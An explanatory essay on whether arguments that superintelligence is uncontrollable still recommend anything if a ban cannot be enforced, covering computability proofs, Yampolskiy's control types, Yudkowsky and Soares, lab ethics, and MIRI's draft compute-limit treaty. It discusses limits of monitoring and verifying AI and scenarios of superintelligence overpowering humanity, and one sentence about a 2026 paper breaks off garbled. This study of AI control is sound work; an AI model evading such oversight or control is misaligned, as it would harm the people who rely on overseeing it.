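# What arguments that superintelligence is uncontrollable recommend if a ban cannot be enforced

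## What do uncontrollability arguments claim, and when is a ban unenforceable?

Superintelligence is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but the leading AI companies say they intend to build it. In August 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, wrote in *The Problem* that they would be uncomfortable ruling out that AI more capable than any human could arrive within a year or two.

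Some researchers make uncontrollability arguments, which claim that humans could not keep a superintelligent system under control and conclude that nobody should build one. The policy that follows most naturally is a worldwide ban. Some critics of a ban do not dispute the argument but think a ban would not work. If a ban would not work, whether the argument still recommends anything depends on exactly what it claims. There are at least three versions, which differ on whether more years of research could make control possible.

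Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, collected dozens of published definitions of "control" before settling on the question of how humanity can remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, summarize a scheme by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that divides control methods into two kinds. Capability control limits what the system can do, for example by cutting it off from the outside world (a "box"), running it on inferior hardware, or setting tripwires that shut it down. Motivation selection shapes the system's aims, for instance by programming in ethical rules or teaching it to stay within certain bounds.

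### The argument from the halting problem

Bostrom described many ways in which these methods could backfire. Alfonseca and colleagues assume the best case, in which engineers have written, in a precise programming language, a perfectly reliable set of strategies for keeping people from harm. They argue that even then no one could guarantee containment, based on computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems algorithms can solve. The journal version, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, drew a good deal of press coverage.

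The proof rests on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no algorithm gives the right answer for every program and every input. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) offers an analogy in which a librarian compiles a catalog that states, for every book, whether it will have a sequel. One author looks up the entry for their own book and does the opposite of what it predicts, so no entry for that book can be correct. Similarly, if a program runs a halting test on itself and then does the opposite of what the test predicts, no answer the test gives about that program can be correct.

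Alfonseca and colleagues model a superintelligent machine as a program R that takes the state of the world, D, as input and acts on the world according to its output. To contain it, someone must be able to compute a function Harm(R, D), which returns "true" if running R on D will harm humans and "false" otherwise. The proof that nobody can compute this function in general goes as follows.

1. Suppose that the test exists, so that Harm(R, D) always finishes and always gives the right answer, for every program and every input.
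2. Take any program T and input I, and write a new program called HaltHarm. It first runs T on I, isolated from the outside world. If that run ever finishes, it goes on to a routine that harms people.
3. The isolated run cannot hurt anyone. HaltHarm therefore does harm if T halts on I, and only then.
4. Apply the supposed test to HaltHarm. (Nobody has to run HaltHarm; the test only has to predict what it would do.) "True" means that T halts, and "false" means that it runs forever. The test has now solved the halting problem for every T and I, which Turing proved impossible, so the test cannot exist.

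This concerns programs in general. The paper extends it to superintelligence by assuming that R can simulate a universal Turing machine, meaning a program able to run any other program, and that the world can supply it with any program as input. The problem then applies even to a single fixed machine, because nobody can check in advance every input the world might give it.

A related result, Rice's theorem, extends the conclusion from harm to any property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that no general test can therefore determine whether a program is superintelligent, so people might not know when a superintelligence had arrived. This matters for bans as well as for control.

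This result rules out a single safety test that works for all programs. It may still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe, and this is easy for a program that adds two numbers and stops. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that no one can prove that launching a phone app will not set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war. People use their phones anyway, and are right to. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this "practical safety" carries over to superintelligence, but they also write that computability theory cannot settle the matter. The result is not specific to machines, either. In an interview with Yuan (2021), Alfonseca compared AI of human-level generality to people and asked whether anyone can control a human being in all circumstances. Because the theorem also covers phone apps, it cannot by itself justify banning superintelligence while allowing phones. A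 ban needs a further reason, such as how much damage a failure would do.

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge drew the same boundary in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which said that the theorem leaves room for practical work on the foundations of safety. Melo and colleagues suggest that some of this work could start from components proved to have the desired property and combine them only by operations that preserve it. Every system built this way has the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. A simpler device is a filter, a second program that checks each output before release and substitutes a harmless default if the output fails the check. The filter works for any model that is certain to finish its computation.

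This approach has considerable drawbacks. Somebody has to write the judge by stating in code which outputs are acceptable, and this is a large part of what made control hard to begin with. An agent that runs in a loop may also never produce a final output for the judge to inspect, so Melo and colleagues would force every system to stop after a limited number of steps. They note in their preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), that even this only makes it possible in principle to check whether a system is aligned. The check could still show that the system is not aligned, or take far too long.

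Alfonseca and colleagues had anticipated this kind of answer. They write that engineers do formally verify software, but only for highly restricted programs and inputs, as in train scheduling. Those techniques do not extend to a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty or climate change, which has to take in the state of the world. So the disagreement is about whether a system restricted enough to verify could still be capable enough to count as superintelligent, and no theorem answers that question.

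People are still developing the argument. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI*, a 2026 paper that applies Gödel's and Turing's theorems to AI|

One paper concludes that any sufficiently expressive system will behave in ways nobody can predict. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, responds directly to Melo and colleagues. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one can verify a single fixed system with finite memory at a single moment, though in the worst case the computation would take impractically long. But when a system rewrites itself, no algorithm can tell in general, from its being safe now, whether it will still be safe after its next modification. Appointing a second AI as supervisor doesn't help, because a supervisor able to audit the first would need auditing too.

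This is a better argument than the original, since a superintelligence might well modify itself. But it is again a result about all systems and all ways of modifying them, taken together. A developer could accept only modifications that come with a checkable proof of safety. Gumbau Mezquita calls this technique a sacrifice, because the system loses some generality, speed or exactness. The theorem therefore supports the claim that there is a trade-off between how freely a system may change itself and how much anyone can certify about it.

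### Yampolskiy's four kinds of control

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, makes the broadest claim of the three. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that people can fully control a program that plays tic-tac-toe. He also places the burden of proof on those who think superintelligence can be controlled. Computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before devoting resources to it, and he thinks nobody has done so for controlling superintelligence.

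He distinguishes four kinds of control, which he illustrates with a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a restroom and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it stops at a gym without waiting for an order, because it has worked out that the passenger would benefit from exercise.

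Explicit control is dangerous, as the highway example shows. Yampolskiy argues that it is also incoherent, because a machine ordered to "Disobey!" violates the order whether it obeys or not. Under delegated control, the machine makes the decisions instead of humans. His example is an old proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, that an AI should carry out what humanity would wish if people knew more and thought faster. An AI that serves this idealized humanity is not under the control of present-day humanity, and might do things that people today would hate. Implicit and aligned control lie between these extremes, and he holds that they trade some safety for some control without guaranteeing either. Merging humans with machines does not help, because the brain becomes a bottleneck that the combined system eventually drops.

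He backs this up with impossibility results from other fields. Under a theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, the simplest fully successful regulator of a system must be a model of that system. Yampolskiy infers that people cannot regulate a superintelligence, because they cannot model a mind far beyond their own. He concludes that no possible design for superintelligence is safe. This is the strict impossibility claim, which holds that no method could ever control a superintelligence, however long people search for one.

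The main reply is that Yampolskiy has proved something much weaker than that superintelligence is uncontrollable. *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy 2022), the journal version, states the result as a limit on having both safety and control "with 100% certainty", which no technology offers. The "Disobey!" paradox applies to soldiers as much as to machines, and armies still function. An AI that responded to it by reporting that the order was contradictory would be out of control only in a sense that nobody fears.

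Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky as saying that a real impossibility proof would have to show, for example, that no AI could modify itself many times while keeping its cumulative probability of failure low and bounded. The four-part argument does not show that. Yudkowsky also objected that a claim of impossibility covers every design anyone will ever think of, so one counterexample refutes it. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher whom Yampolskiy quotes, thought that early failures to solve the problem were only weak evidence about its difficulty.

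Yampolskiy answers that partial safety is no safety when extinction is possible. This has some merit, because small risks add up. If a method of control has a 1% chance of failing each year, the chance that it fails within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Permanent control would need a risk that keeps shrinking over time, which is demanding but not necessarily impossible. Yampolskiy also writes that people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts, and he wants more safety research and consideration of partial bans. I think the evidence supports the claim that superintelligence can never be controlled with certainty, but not the stronger claim that it can never be controlled.

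### Yudkowsky and Soares on present techniques

Yudkowsky's own claim is logically weaker but more alarming in practice. With Nate Soares, MIRI's president, he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025. *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page on the book's website, repeats its central claim that if anyone builds a superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques", and with anything like the present understanding of AI, everyone on Earth will die. This is the conditional claim that superintelligence cannot be controlled with present techniques and understanding, but might be controllable later.

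Yudkowsky made the same distinction in an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin*: "None of this is about anything being impossible in principle." He suggested that a textbook from a hundred years in the future would contain simple ideas that actually work. In the copy hosted by MIRI, he adds that he does not call any of the difficulties impossible for ordinary human science to solve, given 100 years and unlimited retries.

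*How long would it take to solve the ASI alignment problem?*, a page on the book's website, argues that being able to retry matters more than having more time (ASI is artificial superintelligence). A hundred years with unlimited retries would probably be enough, but three hundred years of theory, without the chance to see what happens when an AI becomes radically smarter, would very likely end in a wrong answer. The page compares this to astronomy, where scholars agreed for centuries that the Sun went around the Earth, until Galileo's telescope showed them moons circling Jupiter. Astronomers survived their mistake, but on this view, a mistake with superintelligence would kill the people who discovered it.

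Researchers who think the problem is solvable tend to dispute this point. Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn't solved*, that developers can improve their safeguards step by step along with their models. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a reply to the book, proposes that people first make AIs of roughly human ability trustworthy, and then have those AIs do the remaining work. Both answers assume that developers can learn from failures in weaker systems and try again. How well this works depends on how far lessons from a system that could not overpower humanity apply to the first one that could. Yudkowsky and Soares expect those lessons to fail at that step, and nobody can test this directly without risking that the system does overpower humanity.

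On time, the three arguments compare as follows.

| Argument | What it puts out of reach | Could more years of research change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Alfonseca and colleagues | A test that identifies every harmful program | No for the test. The theorem leaves open whether people could design a particular safe system. |
| Yampolskiy | Any design that is both safe and under human control | No. Research can lower the risk but never remove it. |
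| Yudkowsky and Soares | Survival, if people build superintelligence with present techniques | Yes, with about a century and unlimited retries. Probably not without retries, even in three centuries. |

### Four ways a ban can fail

Uncontrollability arguments are arguments for a full halt, in which nobody anywhere develops superintelligence. A ban is a law or treaty, and is only a means to that halt. People who say "the ban won't work" may be referring to any of four failures.

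Governments may never adopt a ban. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), acknowledges that the political will does not yet exist. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that studies where AI is heading, went further. Its researchers hold that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow it down, and they propose a delay until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). A ban in only one country would also achieve little, since development would continue elsewhere. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this and call for a treaty among the major powers.

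Governments may adopt a ban but be unable to verify it, meaning that they cannot be justifiably confident that others are keeping to the rules. Rice's theorem implies that inspectors cannot have a general test that picks out superintelligent programs, so a workable treaty has to regulate something easier to observe. MIRI's draft limits the number of arithmetic operations used in training and relies on tracking AI chips to check compliance. Verification then becomes a practical question about factories, data centers and hidden hardware, which computability theory does not address.

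Enforcement means whatever is done to prevent, stop or punish a violation. It can fail even when verification works perfectly: inspectors might find a forbidden training run on the territory of a nuclear-armed state that refuses to end it. An article in Persuasion argues that governments could both monitor and enforce a prohibition because advanced AI, much like nuclear weapons, depends on a large industrial process. That premise supports monitoring more than enforcement, since a large industrial plant is easy to see, but whether anyone dares to close it depends on who owns it.

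A ban is unenforceable if nobody could reliably detect violations, or if nobody could stop the violations they detected. Whether governments would sign a ban is a separate question, so a forecast that Washington or Beijing will refuse a treaty doesn't show whether inspectors could find hidden chips. The two can be related, though, because a government has less reason to bind itself if it cannot check on its rivals.

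Finally, a ban may be enforceable only for a while. MIRI judges that the measures in its draft treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted them today, but warns that advances in AI capabilities or development methods could weaken them. If better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer chips, a chip limit that once covered every dangerous project will start to miss some.

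How bad it would be for a ban to lapse depends on which uncontrollability argument is true. If the strict impossibility claim is true, a ban must hold forever, and one that lapses after thirty years only postpones the disaster. If the conditional claim is true, a ban has to hold only until people know how to control what they build. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz takes the second view in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, and would keep the prohibition until the risk of extinction and of losing control over the future is very low. Thirty years might be enough if researchers could spend them learning from failures that people survive.

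## What does the argument tell anyone to do if no ban can be enforced?

An uncontrollability argument is about machines, while its conclusion is about what people should do. Several steps lie between the two. One way to fill them in is this:

1. If anyone builds a superintelligence, humans will be unable to control it.
2. A superintelligence that humans cannot control would probably kill everyone or do comparable harm.
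3. No benefit from building one would make up for that.
4. So the best outcome is a full halt, in which nobody builds one.
5. Humanity can bring about a full halt, by adopting a ban and enforcing it.
6. Humanity ought to bring about the best outcome it can.
7. So humanity ought to adopt a ban and enforce it.

Enforceability first matters at step 5. Steps 1 to 4 still hold if inspectors cannot find hidden chips or nobody dares to close an illegal data center, because neither failure makes superintelligence easier to control. A critic who says only that a ban would not work has given no reason to think that building superintelligence is acceptable. But without step 5, the remaining conclusion is only that a world without superintelligence is better than a world with one, which is not enough to settle what anyone should do.

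Step 7 also has nobody to carry it out, because humanity as a whole cannot sign or decide anything. A company can close a project. A state can regulate the companies on its territory and negotiate with other states, and a citizen can vote, donate or protest. None of them can fully halt development alone.

"Nobody should build it" can also be an instruction to each developer separately. In that form it follows from steps 1 to 3 without step 5, because a company that expects its own superintelligence to kill everyone has a reason to stop even without a treaty. But developers rarely face so simple a choice. They are usually deciding whether to train the next model, which is probably not a superintelligence but brings one closer, while several rivals do the same.

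Suppose the directors of one such laboratory accept steps 1 to 4, but expect no enforceable ban and expect their rivals to carry on. Should they stop alone?

### What the laboratory can do and what it would do

Many philosophers accept that "ought implies can", meaning that nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do. In *Oughts, Options, and Actualism*, Jackson and Pargetter (1986) rely on the related principle that no ethical theory should make it impossible for someone to do everything they ought to, even if perhaps nobody ever has.

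The laboratory cannot bring about a full halt, so it has no duty to do so. But it can end its own training runs, so the principle doesn't excuse it for continuing if it otherwise ought to stop. The principle also excuses the laboratories as a group less than it may seem to, because each of them could stop tomorrow. People could obey a ban even if they could get away with breaking it. The obstacle to a full halt is that some developers would choose not to stop, even though they could.

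Philosophers disagree about how much that difference matters. The standard example, which Holly Smith introduced in 1978, is Professor Procrastinate, who has to decide whether to review a student's paper. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version (*Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics*, 2019), the professor is able to write a good review, but if she agreed to do it, she would never get around to it. Possibilists hold that she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best series of acts she can perform. Actualists, among them Jackson and Pargetter, hold that she should decline, because agreeing would actually lead to a worse outcome than declining.

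A laboratory can be in the same position. Its directors might plan to stay at the frontier, where they can study the most capable systems, and to stop once those systems become dangerous.

| Outcome | Professor Procrastinate | The laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Agrees and writes the review. The student gets a first-rate job offer. | Stays at the frontier, learns something useful, and stops in time. |
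| Second best | Declines. The student asks someone else and gets a second-rate offer. | Stops now. |
| Worst | Agrees and never writes it. The student gets no offer. | Stays at the frontier and does not stop. |

If the directors would give in to investors when the time came to stop, an actualist tells them to stop now, while a possibilist tells them to stay and stop later. The possibilist's advice works only if the laboratory does both, and a laboratory that stays but doesn't stop later ends up in the bottom row.

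Possibilists and actualists both have to take the rivals' behavior as given, so neither would tell the directors to act as though their rivals would stop too. Possibilists hold that an agent ought to follow the best course it can itself carry out, and that course doesn't include the rivals' decisions. "Everyone ought to stop, so we ought to" is therefore a bad argument on both views, though its conclusion may be right for other reasons.

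An obvious objection to actualism is that it seems to require Procrastinate both to say no and to say yes and write the review, which is impossible. Jackson and Pargetter reply that he can still do everything he ought. If he did say yes and write, it would no longer be true that he would fail to write, so his reason for saying no would be gone. A blog post, *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), points out that this reply needs a definite fact about what he would do. If he is only overwhelmingly likely to fail, the reason for saying no remains even if he ends up writing the review. The post concludes that he should say no, and that it would merely be nice if he ignored this and wrote the review.

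The laboratory's case is uncertain in this way because its directors cannot know how they will behave in three years, but they can work with a probability. Suppose the best outcome in the table is worth 100, stopping now is worth 40, and the worst outcome is worth 0. Staying is then the better bet only if they are more than 40% likely to stop later. They could raise that chance by, for example, giving outsiders the power to end a training run. If they are unwilling to do that, it is evidence that they are less likely to stop.

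The answer also depends on what stopping is compared with. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) includes a passage in which Jackson and Pargetter separate two questions. Whether someone ought to do a particular thing depends on how it compares with what they would do instead. What they ought to do at that time depends on a comparison of everything they could do, specified in full detail. On the first comparison, a laboratory that would otherwise race ahead ought to stop. On the second, stopping quietly may be worse than stopping and explaining why in public, or than moving the staff to other work.

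### Is the nearest thing to a halt the next best thing?

If a full halt is the ideal and five laboratories are in the race, one of them stopping may not achieve even a fifth of the benefit. *The General Theory of Second Best*, a 1956 economics paper by Lipsey and Lancaster, gives a well-known reason to doubt that a partial step toward an ideal brings a proportional share of its benefit.

The paper starts from the conditions for an efficient economy, in which nobody can become better off without someone else becoming worse off. For any two goods, the rate at which consumers would willingly swap one for the other must equal the rate at which producers can switch from making one to making the other. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, writes this as Fᵢ/Fₙ = Gᵢ/Gₙ. F measures welfare, G describes the limits of production, and each subscript denotes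 the effect of a small change in that good. Good n is the one the others are measured against.

Now suppose that something breaks the equality for one pair of goods, so that F₁/Fₙ = k·G₁/Gₙ for some k other than 1. Lipsey and Lancaster showed that the best allocation still available will generally break the other equalities too, even though people could still meet them. Their corollary, reproduced in the blog post *The second best* (2011), is that a situation that meets more of the conditions is not necessarily, or even likely to be, better than one that meets fewer.

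*A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) quotes a memoir in which Lancaster recalls his own example of three industries. One is competitive, one is a monopoly that nobody can change, and the third is a monopoly that the government regulates. Under the usual rule, the regulator would set the price at marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit. But the unregulated monopoly overcharges, so people already buy too little from it, and a cheap substitute from the regulated industry would draw even more buyers away. The best price for the regulated industry is therefore generally above marginal cost. Gradoz gives the everyday example of a cook who sets out to bake a chocolate cake and finds there is no chocolate. Following the rest of the recipe is a mistake, and the cook should bake something else or go to a bakery.

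If one laboratory stops alone, the result may be closer to a full halt but no better than the alternatives. Directors who say that less careful rivals would then build superintelligence first are making a second-best argument. Its form is fine, but its content is hard to combine with step 1. Yampolskiy writes that if nobody properly controls a superintelligence, it doesn't matter who programmed it, because the consequences will be disastrous for everyone. A careful builder is better than a careless one only if care can change the result, and someone who believes the strict impossibility claim thinks it can't. Someone who believes the conditional claim can prefer the careful laboratory only if it would use its lead to learn how to control such a system before building it. Directors who accept the uncontrollability argument could still have other reasons to continue, for example that stopping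 would make rivals speed up, or that governments listen more to companies at the frontier.

The theorem does not show that half measures are usually bad. It concerns quantities that vary smoothly and trade off against each other, unlike the choice of whether to stop, so only the informal warning applies here. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, adds that if total value is a sum of separate goods, and more of each is always better, then the attainable state closest to the ideal seems to be the best one. Wiens's *Assessing ideal theories* (2016) likewise concludes that the theorem is no general objection to aiming reforms at an ideal, though it means reformers must study causes and compare alternatives.

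Whether getting closer to a halt is an improvement depends on how the laboratories affect each other. It is an improvement if each laboratory that stops delays superintelligence by a few months whatever the others do, but it may not be if stopping hands staff, chips and customers to a faster rival. The directors can't work out which of these is true from philosophy or welfare economics.

### The remaining options

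Someone who accepts steps 1 to 4 but gives up on step 5 still has at least five options, most of which are compatible with each other.

A laboratory that abstains alone at least avoids building the fatal system itself. If it is two years ahead of everyone else, stopping could also delay superintelligence considerably, but if it is one of six roughly equal competitors, stopping might cause almost no delay. Under this argument, the leader therefore has a stronger reason to stop than the others, although it also has the most money to lose.

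Working for a ban still makes sense if step 5 is false only for now. A voter cannot verify anything in a foreign data center but can support politicians who would fund better inspection. A weakly enforced ban would also bind developers who prefer to obey the law, and might help a laboratory that wants to stop justify that decision to its investors. But such a ban risks restraining only scrupulous developers. Whether governments would keep it depends on their incentives, and especially on what each expects its rivals to do.

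Slowing development requires less of everyone, and a single company or state can start it. As with a ban that lapses, the delay could lead to a safe superintelligence only if the conditional claim is right; otherwise, people would gain only the extra years.

A fourth possibility is to build only narrower systems. Yampolskiy favors investigating "Comprehensive AI Services," a collection of powerful but specialized AIs, each easier to control than a single general one. He argues that a narrow system has a finite range of choices, so engineers can in principle find and correct every bad one, while a general system can fail in endless ways. People would give up some general capability but keep superhuman performance in particular fields, and they would still have to work out how everything fits together.

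Building only narrow systems lets a laboratory go on earning money, so the option deserves some suspicion. Yampolskiy himself says that narrow services may act like a general AI when combined, and that someone still has to establish where controllable systems end and uncontrollable ones begin. He also quotes Rob Bensinger of MIRI, who thinks that the related plan to build tools rather than agents either fails or runs into much the same hazards. Building narrow systems also doesn't stop other people from building general ones. Yampolskiy expects less restricted designs to win any long competition, so the plan needs some limit on competitors, and that limit would have to be enforced.

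The last option is to continue research on control in case the argument is wrong. Yampolskiy supports this even though he thinks no design for a controllable superintelligence can exist. He compares his results to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which showed that some mathematical truths have no proof in a given system but did not lead mathematicians to give up. He wants more people and money for safety research, and he wants researchers to examine safety mechanisms for weaknesses, since a feature that lets operators correct an AI could also let an attacker in. He also writes that "nothing should be taken off the table" and suggests considering limited moratoriums and partial bans on certain types of AI.

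He also recommends that people be able to undo their decision, whatever path they choose. By his own account, nobody could recall a superintelligence once it was out of control, so this requirement alone would rule out building one. His support for safety research seems to conflict with his view that partial safety is no safety when extinction is possible. The two are consistent if he means that no partial safety is good enough to justify building superintelligence, but that some is still better than none if people build it anyway.

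### Could safety research make things worse?

Tamlyn Hunt, a scholar of philosophy and neuroscience, accepts Yampolskiy's premises but rejects that conclusion. In *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, published in Scientific American, he argues that safeguards that work only with some probability are useless because a superintelligence would find any gap in them. He adds that efforts to make AI "safer" do harm by letting developers carry on in the belief that somebody will find a real solution in time. Hunt wants a global pause in frontier development while people hold a collective debate.

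Hunt put this to Yampolskiy, who answered that safety work might raise the chance of a controllable AI from 1% to perhaps 2%. Hunt thought the increase was more like one in a trillion to two in a trillion, and Yampolskiy joked that this still left a chance. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, told Hunt that nothing in the real world is perfect and that safeguards are either good enough or not.

Whether research on controlling superintelligence reduces the risk of disaster depends on how much it encourages people to build it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that someone will build superintelligence, and that research raises the chance of controlling it from 1% to 2%, as on Yampolskiy's figures. The research then lowers the risk of disaster from 79.2% (0.80 × 0.99) to 78.4% (0.80 × 0.98). But if it also reassures investors and governments, and this raises the chance that someone builds superintelligence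 above about 80.8%, the gain is lost. On Hunt's figures, almost any reassurance would do more harm than the research does good.

Hunt's objection counts against safety research mainly when a pause is achievable. If superintelligence is nearly certain to arrive anyway, research can't make it much more likely. With Yampolskiy's figures and a starting chance of arrival above 99%, the research is worth doing even if it makes arrival certain, unless it also brings the date forward. Hunt does not say what safety researchers should do if a pause isn't achievable.

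The effect on developers could also be the opposite. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016), a survey of AI failures, expects that confinement and safety engineering will at best delay the full outbreak of problems. But it suggests that efforts to build general AI may shrink as more researchers study the subject and see the danger, just as concern about chemical and biological weapons and human cloning reduced work in those fields, at least temporarily. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

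Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety* (2024), go further than Hunt and argue that safety measures could be harmful even if they work as intended. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but will not prevent her fall. A fall now would break a few bones, and a fall from higher up could kill her, so nobody should give her the chalk.

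The version for AI has four premises. The first is that a safety failure, meaning an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, is certain to happen at some point. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse the expected outcome. The third is that safety measures increase how powerful AI can be expected to be by then. The fourth is that people should not do what they expect to make things worse. The conclusion is that people should not provide the safety measures. The argument doesn't apply to most ordinary precautions, since sterilizing a scalpel, for example, doesn't make scalpels more dangerous over time.

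Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle for anyone who finds the conclusion repugnant, and consider three kinds of reply. "Optimists" deny that failure is certain. Cappelen and colleagues answer that safety would have to improve faster than the danger grows, but it depends on fallible people and institutions, and near-perfect precision is much harder to achieve than destruction. Even if AI helped with safety, so that protection and danger grew together, a single bad fluctuation could still cause failure, and the damage would be worse the later it happened.

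"Mitigators" accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage. According to the argument, mitigation faces the same obstacles, and some damage, such as deaths, cannot be repaired. On this view, it might still be worth having measures that both help AI advance and limit the harm when it fails, just as handles fixed to a cliff would help a climber go higher and give her something to grab if she fell.

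"Holists" say that the first failure is the wrong thing to look at. Some expect people to learn more from a serious accident than from a trivial one, or expect the benefits of AI to outweigh even an eventual catastrophe. Others point to cases like the authors' own example, in which a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and only the village can be saved. Saving it makes the first attack fifteen times deadlier, but is plainly the right thing to do. Likewise, these holists see reason to prevent smaller disasters even if a larger one is coming whatever anyone does.

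The authors reply that nobody can be sure the great disaster is coming, and that a smaller one might prompt precautions that avert it. They add that AI that seems safe will attract more funding, which could make the great disaster come sooner, but they admit that this case is complicated.

The climber's first fall ends her climb, but a disaster at one laboratory would end the climb toward superintelligence only if it persuaded the others to stop. If no ban can be enforced, they would have to stop voluntarily. If they carried on, withholding safety measures would just have added a smaller disaster to the larger one. Cappelen and colleagues call it somewhat naive to expect a severe failure to end all climbing forever, yet their own argument needs a milder failure to achieve at least part of that.

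They suggest that policy responses could include banning certain kinds of AI research, restricting hardware, or moving away from certain kinds of safety work. The first two need enforcement, but a laboratory that has decided not to stop could begin the third on its own, by choosing measures that limit the damage of a failure over measures that mainly let it release a more powerful system.

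## What would a treaty that prevents superintelligence have to contain?

Whether governments could enforce a ban depends on what it forbids and who polices it. At least four published proposals specify a limit on the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. The most detailed, MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Aaron Scher and three colleagues, includes a draft treaty of 15 articles.

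Under the first article, each member promises not to build superintelligence or let anyone build it on its territory. The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors never have to apply this definition, because the other members may assume that a developer who exceeds the treaty's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. This avoids the problem that no general test can identify a superintelligent program.

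### Who decides

The United States and China would run the agreement as the first members of an Executive Council, which could admit others and would act only by consensus. A separate technical body would track chips and adjust the limits, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could change the limits at once, but the change would expire after thirty days unless the Council agreed to it. Other members could suggest amendments but not vote on them.

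Scher and colleagues put the United States and China in charge because most frontier development happens there. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If both countries paused but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, is a diplomatic difficulty. The draft suggests copying Taiwan's arrangement under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Taiwan is not a party to that treaty but considers itself bound by it and accepts inspections.

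If an informant reports a hidden data center, any member can ask for a "challenge inspection", which requires the accused state to open the site within 24 hours. But the Council has to approve the inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own satellites and intelligence services, which the draft expects both countries to use anyway.

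### What the draft forbids

The main limit is on training compute, which the draft measures in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

- Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone may train a system without asking.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, developers must report the training run in advance, hand over its code and data for review, and use only methods on an approved list. American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the facility and give written approval.
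- Above 10^24 FLOP, training is illegal, although the technical body may grant exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.

By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP, and anyone can download many of them. The treaty can't recall these models, so it limits further training of them to 10^23 FLOP.

People could evade limits on training by training in secret, so the draft also regulates hardware. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, must keep it in a declared and monitored facility. The threshold is 16 partly because a cluster of that size, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, needs about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, and very few individuals own one. Owners keep their chips and can still run existing models, but the operator must switch the chips off if inspectors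 cannot establish what they are being used for. The technical body would also track new chips from the factory to the data center, and any factory it could not monitor would have to stop making them.

The draft also restricts research, because better methods could let developers get around a limit on computing power. The restrictions cover more efficient ways to train general-purpose AI, methods for spreading training over many small sites, and better AI chips. Members must also stop people from publishing or teaching work on prohibited topics. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, remains legal. The United States and China would interview researchers, monitor where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough that governments might be able to keep track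 of many of them.

### Violators, outsiders and states that leave

The draft's first defense against states outside the treaty is to deny them hardware. Members may not sell them AI chips or chipmaking machines without an authorization that the technical body would normally refuse. Even between members, sales of chipmaking machines need the Council's consent, because a state might join, build up a chip industry and then leave. Scher and colleagues expect American and Chinese influence, together with access to chips, to bring nearly every country into the treaty.

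If a member suspects a violation, the responses escalate.

1. It asks the other state for an explanation, which is due within five days.
2. If this does not settle the matter, the Council can order closer monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions.
3. As a last resort, members may take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers.

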